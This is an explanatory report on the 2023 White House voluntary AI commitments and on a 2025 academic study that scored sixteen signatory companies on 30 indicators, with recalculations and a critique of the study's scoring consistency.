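# Academic scoring of compliance with the White House voluntary AI commitments

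## What the companies promised in 2023, and the first attempts to check

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI that sixteen technology companies made to the United States government in 2023 and 2024. The promises were not legally binding, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the promises down into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored each company on its own public documents. The average score was 53%.

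Whether 53% is a bad mark depends a good deal on what exactly the companies had promised.

### The eight promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) contains the original text of the commitments and groups them under safety, security and trust.

The first of the two safety promises is to red-team models, which means deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully in order to find their weaknesses. The companies agreed to do this for all major public releases of new models, using independent experts as well as their own staff. They would give "significant attention" to five areas: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with hacking; what a model can do once it has tools or can control physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination. The promise also covers AI safety research, such as work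 on how AI systems reach their decisions (interpretability).

The second safety promise is to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Each company agreed to set up or join a forum to do this. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did so almost at once, founding the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023, and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

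The third promise, under security, is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The companies said they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, store the weights in a secure environment, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The fourth promise is to reward outsiders who report flaws. A company could do this through prizes or contests, or by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, a standing reward that software firms have long offered to people who find flaws in their products.

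The remaining four promises concern trust. The fifth covers content provenance, meaning marks or metadata that show whether AI made an image, video or recording. A watermark is one such mark, a signal that the generating system embeds in the content itself. The companies also agreed to build tools that let people check whether a piece of content came from their systems. The promise excludes text and anything plainly artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

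The sixth promise is to publish a report with every significant new model. Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing the company used to judge whether the model was fit to release. The seventh is to give priority to research on societal risks. Its wording is very general. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (the staff who deal with misuse of a product), and to advancing privacy and protecting children. The eighth is to support the use of advanced AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, to support the training of students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

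The promises vary widely in how specific they are. An outsider can easily check whether a company's bug bounty covers its AI models, but it is much harder to say what would count as breaking a general promise to advance privacy.

### Who signed, and for which models

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple was the last to sign, in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

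The second group included a chipmaker and several business software companies. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the promises fit such companies badly. For example, a firm that builds few models of its own has few model weights to protect.

In the July 2023 commitments, a scope clause limited any promise that mentioned particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Those promises therefore covered the next generation of models, but not GPT-4 or anything else the seven companies had already released.

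The word "current" also becomes ambiguous once the frontier moves. If it means July 2023, the promises cover every later model stronger than GPT-4. If it means the day of each release, a company that always came second would never have to red-team anything. The list of named models makes the first reading more natural, but the clause doesn't rule out the second.

The July wording would have required almost nothing of many of the September signatories, since a company can sell AI products for years without building the strongest model in the industry. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the second round, therefore applied the promises to models more powerful than the best one the signing company itself had produced, regardless of how they compared with competitors' models.

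That change widened the promises for weaker developers, but other changes in the same text gave companies more leeway. Under a new sentence, companies had different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. They now had to give attention to the five areas of red-teaming only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law and with a company's contracts. Neither text makes clear whether the first seven companies moved to the September wording or kept their own, so anyone scoring compliance strictly would have to check which version each company signed.

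### What the White House left out

Neither version defines success. The companies promised "robust" watermarking and a "multi-faceted" red-teaming regime, but nobody specified how much of either would be enough. The White House said the companies were making the promises "immediately", but it set no deadlines for putting measures such as a bug bounty or an insider threat programme in place.

The promises also lacked monitoring and penalties. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some of them called for outside oversight of commercial AI systems but gave no detail on who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. The administration was fairly open about this, calling the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations and writing that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS),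 a Washington think tank, made a similar point in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describing the promises as a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

The commitments are hard to check mainly because most of them did not include a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues write that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged the companies to do so. That is nearly right, but under the first commitment the companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the reports that the sixth calls for.

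The other six promises do not require companies to disclose what they have done. This hardly matters for some measures, such as bug bounties, which work only if outsiders know about them. But a company could run an excellent insider threat programme for years without mentioning it in public, possibly for good security reasons. An outsider who finds no public evidence of a programme therefore cannot tell whether one exists.

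### The first checks

Journalists were the first to try to check the promises, and they did it by asking the companies. Kevin Roose wrote about the promises in The New York Times in July 2023, the month of the first signing. A year later, Melissa Heikkilä made a fuller attempt for MIT Technology Review, asking the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. All except Inflection answered. She also collected comments from outside researchers.

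According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research. She found less evidence of progress on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outside reporting. These three require a company to deal with people outside it, whereas it can do most of its testing and research in private.

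Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, was one of the experts the magazine quoted. According to the headline of *Hickok*, a notice on the university's website (Hindi, 2024), she judged that the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI. She wanted the United States to regulate.

Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with Roose's and Heikkilä's. Their main objection is that the earlier work considered only the brief replies that companies gave to journalists. This is a little unfair to Heikkilä, who also drew on outside researchers, but the objection to the replies is sound. A company that answers a reporter chooses which activities to mention. It has an incentive to list its successes under the promises they fit best, and no incentive to volunteer that a programme does not exist. The replies are also hard to compare, because each of the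 six companies answered in its own words. And they rarely show whether a promise changed anything, since a company may describe work it would have done anyway.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from the same anniversary in 2024, relied more on critics and called adherence "patchy". Its author disclosed having a partner who worked at Google DeepMind. The article's main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI developers' safety work for a project called AI Lab Watch. He said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five areas in the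 red-teaming promise. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which one could regard as a precursor to self-copying.

Stein-Perlman did not think most of this amounted to a clear breach. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, though often weakly. He also considered the wording on bounties so loose that a company could exclude many model problems from its programme and still arguably keep its word. The July 2023 wording committed companies to self-replication tests only for models beyond the industry frontier, so anyone calling the omission of those tests a broken promise would have to show that Microsoft or Meta had released such a model.

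Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of its 2024 model GPT-4o into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." This testimony is damaging, but the red-teaming promise sets no minimum length of testing, so on the text alone, a hurried week might count as keeping it.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, told Transformer that even where companies said their red-teaming was comprehensive, outsiders did not know the results or what exactly the companies were testing for. All these checks had run into the same problem. The journalists had established that the companies were taking some action under most of the headings, but they had no agreed standard for how much was enough and no way to compare the companies' records. No one had yet examined the nine companies that signed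 after July 2023 in the same way.

### Where the promises stand now

President Biden built on the promises in an executive order on AI in October 2023. The Trump administration revoked that order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), but Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the promises. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The texts do not specify whose regulations would count, so a company with customers in Europe might argue that the European Union's AI Act has already released it from some of its promises.

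President Trump's administration has since made a narrower request. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House directed agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

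CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September. Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that every other developer will have understood this as a threat.

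In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reported on 30 September 2026 that six companies had signed a new four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump, with independent audits among its main points. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, but xAI had not.

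## How the 2025 study turned promises into 30 yes-or-no tests

Wang and colleagues wrote the common standard that the journalists had lacked and applied it to all sixteen signatories. They took the method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers that two of the study's four authors had helped create.

### From the White House text to the indicators

Each of the 30 tests, which the authors call indicators, starts from an excerpt of the White House text. In one sentence of the seventh promise, for example, companies commit to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The authors made four indicators from these and left out the sentence's fifth item, managing the risks of AI proactively. Each of the eight promises has between two and seven indicators.

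| Commitment | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | Internal testing; external testing; coverage of all the listed risks |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | Sharing with companies; sharing with government; joining a forum; whether that forum shares information on risks |
| 3. Model weight security | 3 | Secure storage; insider threat detection; limits on staff access |
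| 4. Third-party reporting | 2 | New bounties or prizes; AI systems in an existing bug bounty |
| 5. Content provenance | 4 | Audio; images and video; detection tools; work on shared standards |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; safety evaluations; societal risks; adversarial testing |
| 7. Societal risk research | 4 | Trust and safety teams; safety research; privacy; children |
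| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | Research; education and training; public understanding |
| Total | 30 | |

Each indicator is worth one point, and a company's overall score is the share of the 30 points it earns. A promise with more indicators therefore counts for more. Public reporting makes up 23% of the total and third-party reporting only 7%, although the White House never ranked one above the other. The difference comes from how many separate items the drafters listed in each paragraph.

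The authors admit that yes-or-no scoring loses detail, but they preferred it because narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's personal judgement. They published a reason, and usually a source, for each score, so readers can find any score they disagree with, change it and recalculate the result.

### What counted as evidence

The scorers accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so the whistleblower's account of rushed testing at OpenAI could not affect the company's score. Wang and colleagues defend this as fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. However, nobody outside a company had to confirm its statements, so it could gain a point for a programme that works badly.

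The authors first searched by hand for the main documents on each company's AI products, such as technical reports, usage policies, bounty pages and model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's uses and limits. Then they used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search service, once for each pairing of a company with an indicator. Each query was, in effect, a request for a list, with links, of things the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator. The authors checked each linked source themselves and did not use Perplexity for scoring. Finally, they compiled the sources for all 480 pairs.

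A company scored one on an indicator if this search turned up enough documentation to show that the company had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. The authors acknowledge that companies take documents down or bury them deep in their websites, so some zeros may come from pages the authors missed.

The cut-off date was 31 December 2024, five months after Apple signed and at least fifteen months after the other companies did. The authors may not have applied it in every case. Amazon and Microsoft each received a bounty point based on a web page listed as accessed on 24 May 2025. Those pages may well have been the same in December, but the citations can't confirm it. Google received a point for stating the intended uses of its flagship model, Gemini, but the cited source is the model card for Gemma, a separate family of models.

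### Two scorers, then four

Two authors independently scored all 480 pairs, recording a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the remaining 117 and settled on a final score for each.

Wang and colleagues explain that they refined some of the criteria while scoring, as disagreements came to light. This was probably unavoidable because the commitments are so vague, but it means they wrote some of the rules after seeing which companies would pass.

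An agreement rate of 75.6% sounds high, but two people who answered yes-or-no questions at random would also agree fairly often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two scorers reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the scorers did no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they agreed every time.

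Wang and colleagues report only the raw rate, but an outsider can estimate kappa from it. The estimate assumes that each scorer awarded the point in about 53% of cases, which is the share of points in the final scores. Two people doing that at random would both answer yes in 28% of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both answer no in 22% (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree about half the time. That gives:

kappa ≈ (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

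This is a rough outside estimate, not the authors' own, but it depends little on the assumption. If each scorer's rate were anywhere between 40% and 60%, kappa would still be between 0.49 and 0.53.

The two scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. Researchers commonly call a kappa of that size "moderate". The authors describe their raw rate as "substantial", a word the same convention reserves for kappas above 0.6. They blame the disagreements mainly on the ambiguity of the commitments and on how much the companies' documents vary in detail, which is believable. Still, two people who knew the subject well differed on nearly one score in four. Another group of four might have settled some of those cases differently, so a gap of one or two points between two companies means little.

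### Insider threat detection, from text to score

The third promise includes a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice employees who misuse their access. It was supposed to match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. To meet the study's criterion, a company only has to run insider threat detection for its models or AI services. The authors dropped the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, neither of which an outsider could easily judge.

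Anthropic received the point because, according to the authors, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, indicates that an insider risk programme exists. The only evidence in the policy's October 2024 edition is one sentence in the security standard that then applied to all Anthropic's models by default: "An insider risk program should tie access to job roles." The word "should" leaves it unclear whether Anthropic was describing a practice or an aim. The sentence also concerns access and does not mention detection. Yet the authors gave Anthropic a zero on the neighbouring indicator, about limiting access to weights to the staff who need it, because the policy was not specific enough about weights.

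Meta received a zero on insider threats. According to Wang and colleagues, it had said it intended to introduce detection but had not shown that it had done so. They cite the overview of its safety policies that Meta wrote for the UK's AI Safety Summit, in which Meta (2023) promised that it "will have in place" such a programme for the unreleased weights of future frontier models. But a few sentences earlier, Meta described its existing computing environments for training and evaluating AI models as "supported by a variety of insider threat detection programs".

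That is at least as clear as Anthropic's sentence. Meta wrote it a year before releasing Llama 3.3, the flagship model on which the authors scored the company, but the criterion covers a company's models or AI services in general. If the authors had applied it evenly, they would probably have given the point to both companies, or to neither if a bare statement was too little.

### Where the tests differ from the promises

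The clearest mismatch concerns bounties. The fourth promise lets companies offer new bounties or add AI systems to an existing one. The authors made each route a separate indicator, so a company that keeps its promise by taking one route scores 50%. The excerpts in one appendix obscure the choice between routes, because the first stops just before the "or" and the second replaces it with an ellipsis. Another appendix quotes the whole sentence.

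Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta each scored 50% for adding AI to an existing bounty. Inflection scored 50% for starting a new one, and lost the other point because it had no existing bounty to extend. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points, though the study cites only one document per company for Anthropic's and OpenAI's points. If doing either had earned full marks, the average for this promise would have been 50% instead of 34%.

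One of OpenAI's two points is also open to doubt. The authors justify it by saying that OpenAI had extended its bounty to problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said in 2024 that the bounty did not cover such problems, but the evidence rules kept criticism like his out of the scoring.

Elsewhere the authors added their own conditions, which are often stricter than the White House text. The sixth promise required companies to report the safety evaluations they had conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as they could responsibly publish them. The added criterion requires evaluations of severe risks, such as child safety or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety evaluations of their flagship models but scored zero because they reported no CBRN results. They may well have kept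 the promise as originally worded, since it left them some room to withhold such results.

The eighth promise included helping citizens to understand the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. To earn the point, a company needed a sustained programme that covered all four. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers did not give OpenAI the point because the fund's stated aim was a better understanding of AI's capabilities, only one of the four. No company earned this point, which probably reflects the strictness of the criterion as much as the companies' efforts.

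The indicators can also miss the subject of a promise. The heading of the seventh promise commits companies to research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". Adobe had published research on bias and fairness in language models but got no credit under this promise, because the nearest indicator was AI safety research and the authors did not count fairness research as safety research.

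Some of the tests are more lenient than the promises they measure. The first promise calls for independent experts to help red-team all major new models within its scope. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the external red-teaming point just by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. At this public event in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,500 hackers tested several companies' models, according to Meta. The flagship models of Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI came out in 2024, so nobody could have tested them there. IBM had an outside firm red-team its flagship Granite model but scored zero because it did not explain the firm's methods. Under the promise itself, IBM would probably have ranked ahead of the other four.

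The authors also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. However, the authors note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

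Finally, Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without checking whether the scope clause covered it. They chose flagships because the September text refers to a company's most advanced model and the July text names several flagships as examples. But both texts cover a new model only if it is more powerful than those models. For Microsoft, which signed in July, they scored Phi-4, a small model, without checking whether it was more powerful overall than GPT-4. If it was not, the missing CBRN results did not violate Microsoft's commitments.

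### Whether all companies faced the same standard

Companies earned the point for "red teaming coverage of risks" if their red-teaming covered every risk area in the first promise. Only Anthropic and OpenAI received it. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI documented full coverage in the system card, or safety report, for its model o1. They write that Anthropic earned the point because it described red-teaming on national security, CBRN, and trust and safety. They don't mention tool use or self-replication, both on the White House list, in their explanation of Anthropic's point.

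Google scored zero because its testing did not cover system interaction and tool use, although it did cover CBRN and societal risks. Meta and Amazon scored zero because the authors found no evidence that either company had tested for self-replication or for the effects of system interaction and tool use. The published case for Anthropic has the same gaps.

Anthropic may have deserved the point anyway. The authors credit it under a different indicator with publishing evaluations of autonomous replication and cybersecurity risks for Claude 3.5, but they did not cite those evaluations here, and the entry does not mention tool use. Judging by the published reasons, they seem to have applied the standard unevenly.

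For this indicator, the authors also applied the July wording to every company, without the limit to relevant risks that the White House had added in September. As a result, Adobe and Stability AI, whose flagship models generate images, could have earned the point only by testing whether an image generator can copy itself.

Other scores are similarly inconsistent. Cohere stated that it limited access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it for their role, but it scored zero on access to weights because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google got that point for limiting access to necessary personnel for business purposes, although the published reason does not mention weights either. IBM and Salesforce earned the point for sharing information with other companies by belonging to the AI Alliance, an industry group. Adobe's work in an industry coalition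 on content provenance did not count because the authors knew of no non-public information that its members shared, but they give no evidence that AI Alliance members shared any either.

### Silence and breach

Only ten of the 30 indicators, the seven on public reporting and the three on red-teaming, concern things the companies had promised to disclose. A zero on any of the other twenty does not prove a broken promise, because the company may have done the work without disclosing it.

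Companies seldom keep quiet about their bounties, training schemes or medical research, so silence on those subjects is fair evidence that little is happening. Silence is much weaker evidence about weight security and information sharing. To earn the points for sharing with other companies or with the government, a company had to share non-public information and say publicly that it was doing so. The authors mostly dealt with this by accepting public ties as proof. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum usually counted as sharing with other companies, and the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, counted as sharing with the government.

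Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and concede the point, adding that a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. But they argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also note that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the rest could disclose more without harming themselves.

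The first part of the reply is a good reason to measure disclosure, but promising to run a programme does not commit a company to publishing anything about it.

The second part is more convincing, at least where the only question is whether a programme exists. A thief would learn almost nothing from Anthropic's sentence about insider risk, and OpenAI, which scored zero on that indicator, could have published something similar if it had such a programme. But the point scored on this indicator may measure very little, since the two companies are separated by one published sentence and their actual security may be no different.

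The study's definition of a zero is consistent with this limit, but its abstract goes beyond it in describing the companies' "systemically poor performance on their commitment to model weight security". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the companies published very little about how they protect their weights.

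## What the scores show, and what changes when they are recalculated

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four. Together the sixteen signatories earned 256 of 480 points, which gives the 53.3% average that Wang and colleagues report in their results section.

| Company | Signed | Forum member | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83% |
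| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43% |
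| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13% |

Only one point separates each of the top four companies from the next, so their order is not reliable. The four-point gap between IBM and the two companies just above it is less likely to be due to chance.

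Two of OpenAI's scores could easily have gone the other way. It missed the point for reporting limitations because the system card for its o1 model lacked a "comprehensive description" of them. But the criterion only requires limitations specific to the model, and Stability AI earned the point with a model card that the scorers said "describes some limitations". OpenAI earned the point for reporting on societal risks partly by assessing CBRN risks. Meta had also reported on CBRN risks, but it scored zero because the scorers wanted to see results on matters such as fairness and bias.

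All sixteen companies got the same score on three of the 30 indicators. They all got the point for describing their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. They also all got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by a federal standards agency. None got the point for helping citizens to understand AI. Apple therefore earned only two points beyond those that every company earned.

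### Scores for each promise

| Promise | Average | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| 2. Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Model weight security | 23% | 1 | 10 |
| 4. Third-party reporting | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| 5. Content provenance | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| 6. Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Societal risk research | 55% | 1 | 0 |
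| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |

Weight security has the lowest average by a clear margin. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google earned one each. Only Palantir earned full marks, for reasons explained below, although it disclosed nothing on the subject. According to the paper, the low scores are especially worrying because several governments have singled out protecting weights as important, for instance in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

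The paper's conclusion also names third-party reporting as a particular weakness. It calls the low scores surprising, since a company that offers a bounty wants outsiders to hear about it. It connects the result with work by Shayne Longpre and others, who found that companies' rules for outside researchers were unclear and that researchers might fear legal action for probing AI systems.

That concern may be well founded, but this promise's score was not unusually low. Red-teaming and the eighth promise scored only one percentage point higher, and the strict scoring of bounties lowered this average. Six companies scored zero on red-teaming, arguably the most important of the eight promises for safety, and the paper's conclusion does not mention this.

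Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting, the area where a company's silence comes closest to a breach. Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia earned six, and OpenAI, Cohere, Meta and Microsoft earned five. OpenAI therefore ranks first overall more because of its scores in areas such as red-teaming and information sharing than because of its public reporting.

### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

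The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September.

These two patterns overlap almost completely, because all six Forum members signed in July and only one other company, Inflection, did. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed in September. Its score doesn't support the idea that signing early was itself associated with a high score, though one company is too few to settle the question.

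Forum membership also earned companies points directly. Members got one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The published reason for the second point is simply "The Frontier Model Forum shares information as desired." Non-members could earn the same points in other ways. Stability AI, for example, got the second point for commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material.

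In an outside recalculation that leaves out those two indicators, the members average about 73% and the other companies about 42%. The gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it has some other cause.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signatories scored higher because their business practices suited the promises better. They doubt that the difference comes from having had more time to publish documents, since the September signatories also had more than fifteen months. Their explanation seems likely, because the White House wrote the original text for companies that build powerful general-purpose models and release them to the public, and such companies tend to have system cards and red teams. Wealth alone is not enough for a high score, since Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%, and both are among the richest companies in the world.

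The Forum may also have helped its members, since it has published technical reports partly meant to make voluntary commitments easier to meet. But Amazon and Meta joined only seven months before the study's cut-off date, so membership probably explains little of what they had published by then.

### Points for promises that did not apply

The authors gave a company a point by default when they judged that an indicator did not apply to it. They awarded 36 of these default points, about one in seven of all the points in the study.

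Most of the points that companies received for measures that did not apply to them were for content provenance. Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI each received all four provenance points because their flagship models made no images or audio. Amazon received the audio point because its flagship models made no audio. Palantir also received all three points for weight security because, as far as the authors knew, it did not develop frontier models.

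The paper acknowledges that many companies met the provenance indicators "vacuously" and gives a separate average of 83.9% for the eight companies whose models do make images or audio. That is still higher than the average for any other promise. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that develops a common standard for labelling content. Apple also had image and audio models but scored zero.

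In the overall scores, however, default points count as much as points that a company earned. A company that never had to watermark anything gets the same credit as one that built a watermarking system. Giving such companies zeros would be unfair in the other direction. A better solution is to leave the inapplicable indicators out, so that the score becomes the share of applicable indicators that a company met:

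score = (points − default points) / (30 − default points)

For Palantir, the formula gives (14 − 7) / (30 − 7) = 7/23, or about 30%. Half of its original 14 points were default points. The table applies the formula to the nine companies that received default points. The last column was calculated from the published tables and is not a result of the study, so anyone who relies on it should check it against those tables.

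| Company | Default points | Published score | Score without default points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 80% | 77% |
| Amazon | 1 | 67% | 66% |
| IBM | 4 | 53% | 46% |
| Nvidia | 4 | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | 4 | 50% | 42% |
| Palantir | 7 | 47% | 30% |
| Cohere | 4 | 43% | 35% |
| Scale AI | 4 | 40% | 31% |
| Inflection | 4 | 37% | 27% |

The average for all sixteen companies falls from 53% to about 49%. Palantir drops from tenth place to fourteenth, and Anthropic's lead over Google almost disappears. The gap between Forum members and non-members grows to about 40 percentage points (74% against 34%), because 31 of the 36 default points had gone to non-members. Removing the two information-sharing indicators as well leaves a gap of about 37 points, so the study's main comparison between companies still holds.

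Some of the default points are questionable even by the paper's own criteria. The fourth provenance indicator covers working with other companies on technical standards, which a company can do without making images itself. Nvidia, for example, was working with the US defence research agency DARPA on identifying AI-generated images, as the paper mentions under another indicator. Counting this indicator for all sixteen companies would lower the recalculated average by less than one more point, even if none of the eight had earned it.

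The authors were also inconsistent about which criteria applied to which companies. They scored both Palantir and Scale AI on a software platform instead of a model, but gave only Palantir default points for weight security. This may be because Scale AI had built models, which the authors mention elsewhere. Amazon got a default point for audio because its flagship didn't generate any. Stability AI's flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, is an image generator, yet the company scored zero for audio. That zero might be justified, since the written criterion covers any of a company's publicly available models. But then the authors should have looked beyond the other companies' flagships before giving them default points.

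### What happens if all eight promises count equally

Wang and colleagues also published an average for each company that weights the eight promises equally, however many indicators each has. On that measure Microsoft scores 74% and Google 72%, which reverses their order in the ranking.

Google scored well on public reporting and societal risk research, which together have eleven indicators. Microsoft earned both points for bounties and two of the three for weight security. When all commitments count equally, one bounty indicator is worth 6.25 percentage points and one reporting indicator only 1.8. If Google's extension of its existing bounty had earned full marks, it would score about 78%, putting it back ahead of Microsoft and slightly ahead of Anthropic.

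Other positions depend much less on the scoring method. The six Forum members stay in the top six places and Apple stays last, with or without default points and with either set of weights. Model weight security has the lowest average of any promise in every version.

Equal weighting has its own problem because it makes some default points count for more. Palantir's three points for weight security add 10 percentage points to its ordinary score but 12.5 to its equally weighted score. Neither system is the correct one, and a reader who cares mainly about dangerous models would probably ignore both and look at the scores for red-teaming, weight security and the reporting of safety evaluations.

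### Why the published figures disagree

The study by Wang and colleagues gives three different figures for its average score. The results section gives 53.3%, and the abstract in the proceedings PDF gives 54%. The abstract gives 52% on the proceedings website, where the study appeared in October 2025, and in the study's listing at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

The 52% figure probably comes from an earlier count. One published set of the study's charts leaves out Palantir's three default points for weight security and gives Salesforce and Scale AI one point fewer each, for a total of 251 points, or 52.3%. The origin of the 54% figure is less clear, although adding one point to the current total would make the average round up to 54%.

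The figures for weight security differ by more. The abstract reports an average of 17% and eleven companies with zero, while the results section reports an average of 22.9%. Without Palantir's default points, the companies earned 8 of the 48 available points (17%). Adding those points raises the total to 11 (22.9%) and leaves only ten companies with zero. The results section combines the higher average with the older count of eleven zeros. It also states that no company received full marks, although Palantir did.

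The 17% gives a better idea of what companies had disclosed. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 8 of 45 points, or 18%.

The remaining conflict is over Scale AI's score, which is 11 points (36.7%) in the results section and the company's own table, but the published averages are consistent only with 12 (40%). The extra point is probably for sharing information with other companies. The results section reports that 56.3% of the signatories, or nine companies, earned that point, but the detailed scores support only eight. In Scale AI's table, the authors expressly refuse the point because the company's partnerships were commercial. If 11 is right, the overall average is 53.1% instead of 53.3%.

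These errors are too small to change the study's main findings, but they matter to anyone quoting a single company's score. Palantir's, for example, could be quoted as 37% or 47%, depending on the page.

### Where the authors disagreed with the companies

Eight signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) had published or discussed what they had done about the commitments. Wang and colleagues did not always accept the companies' accounts.

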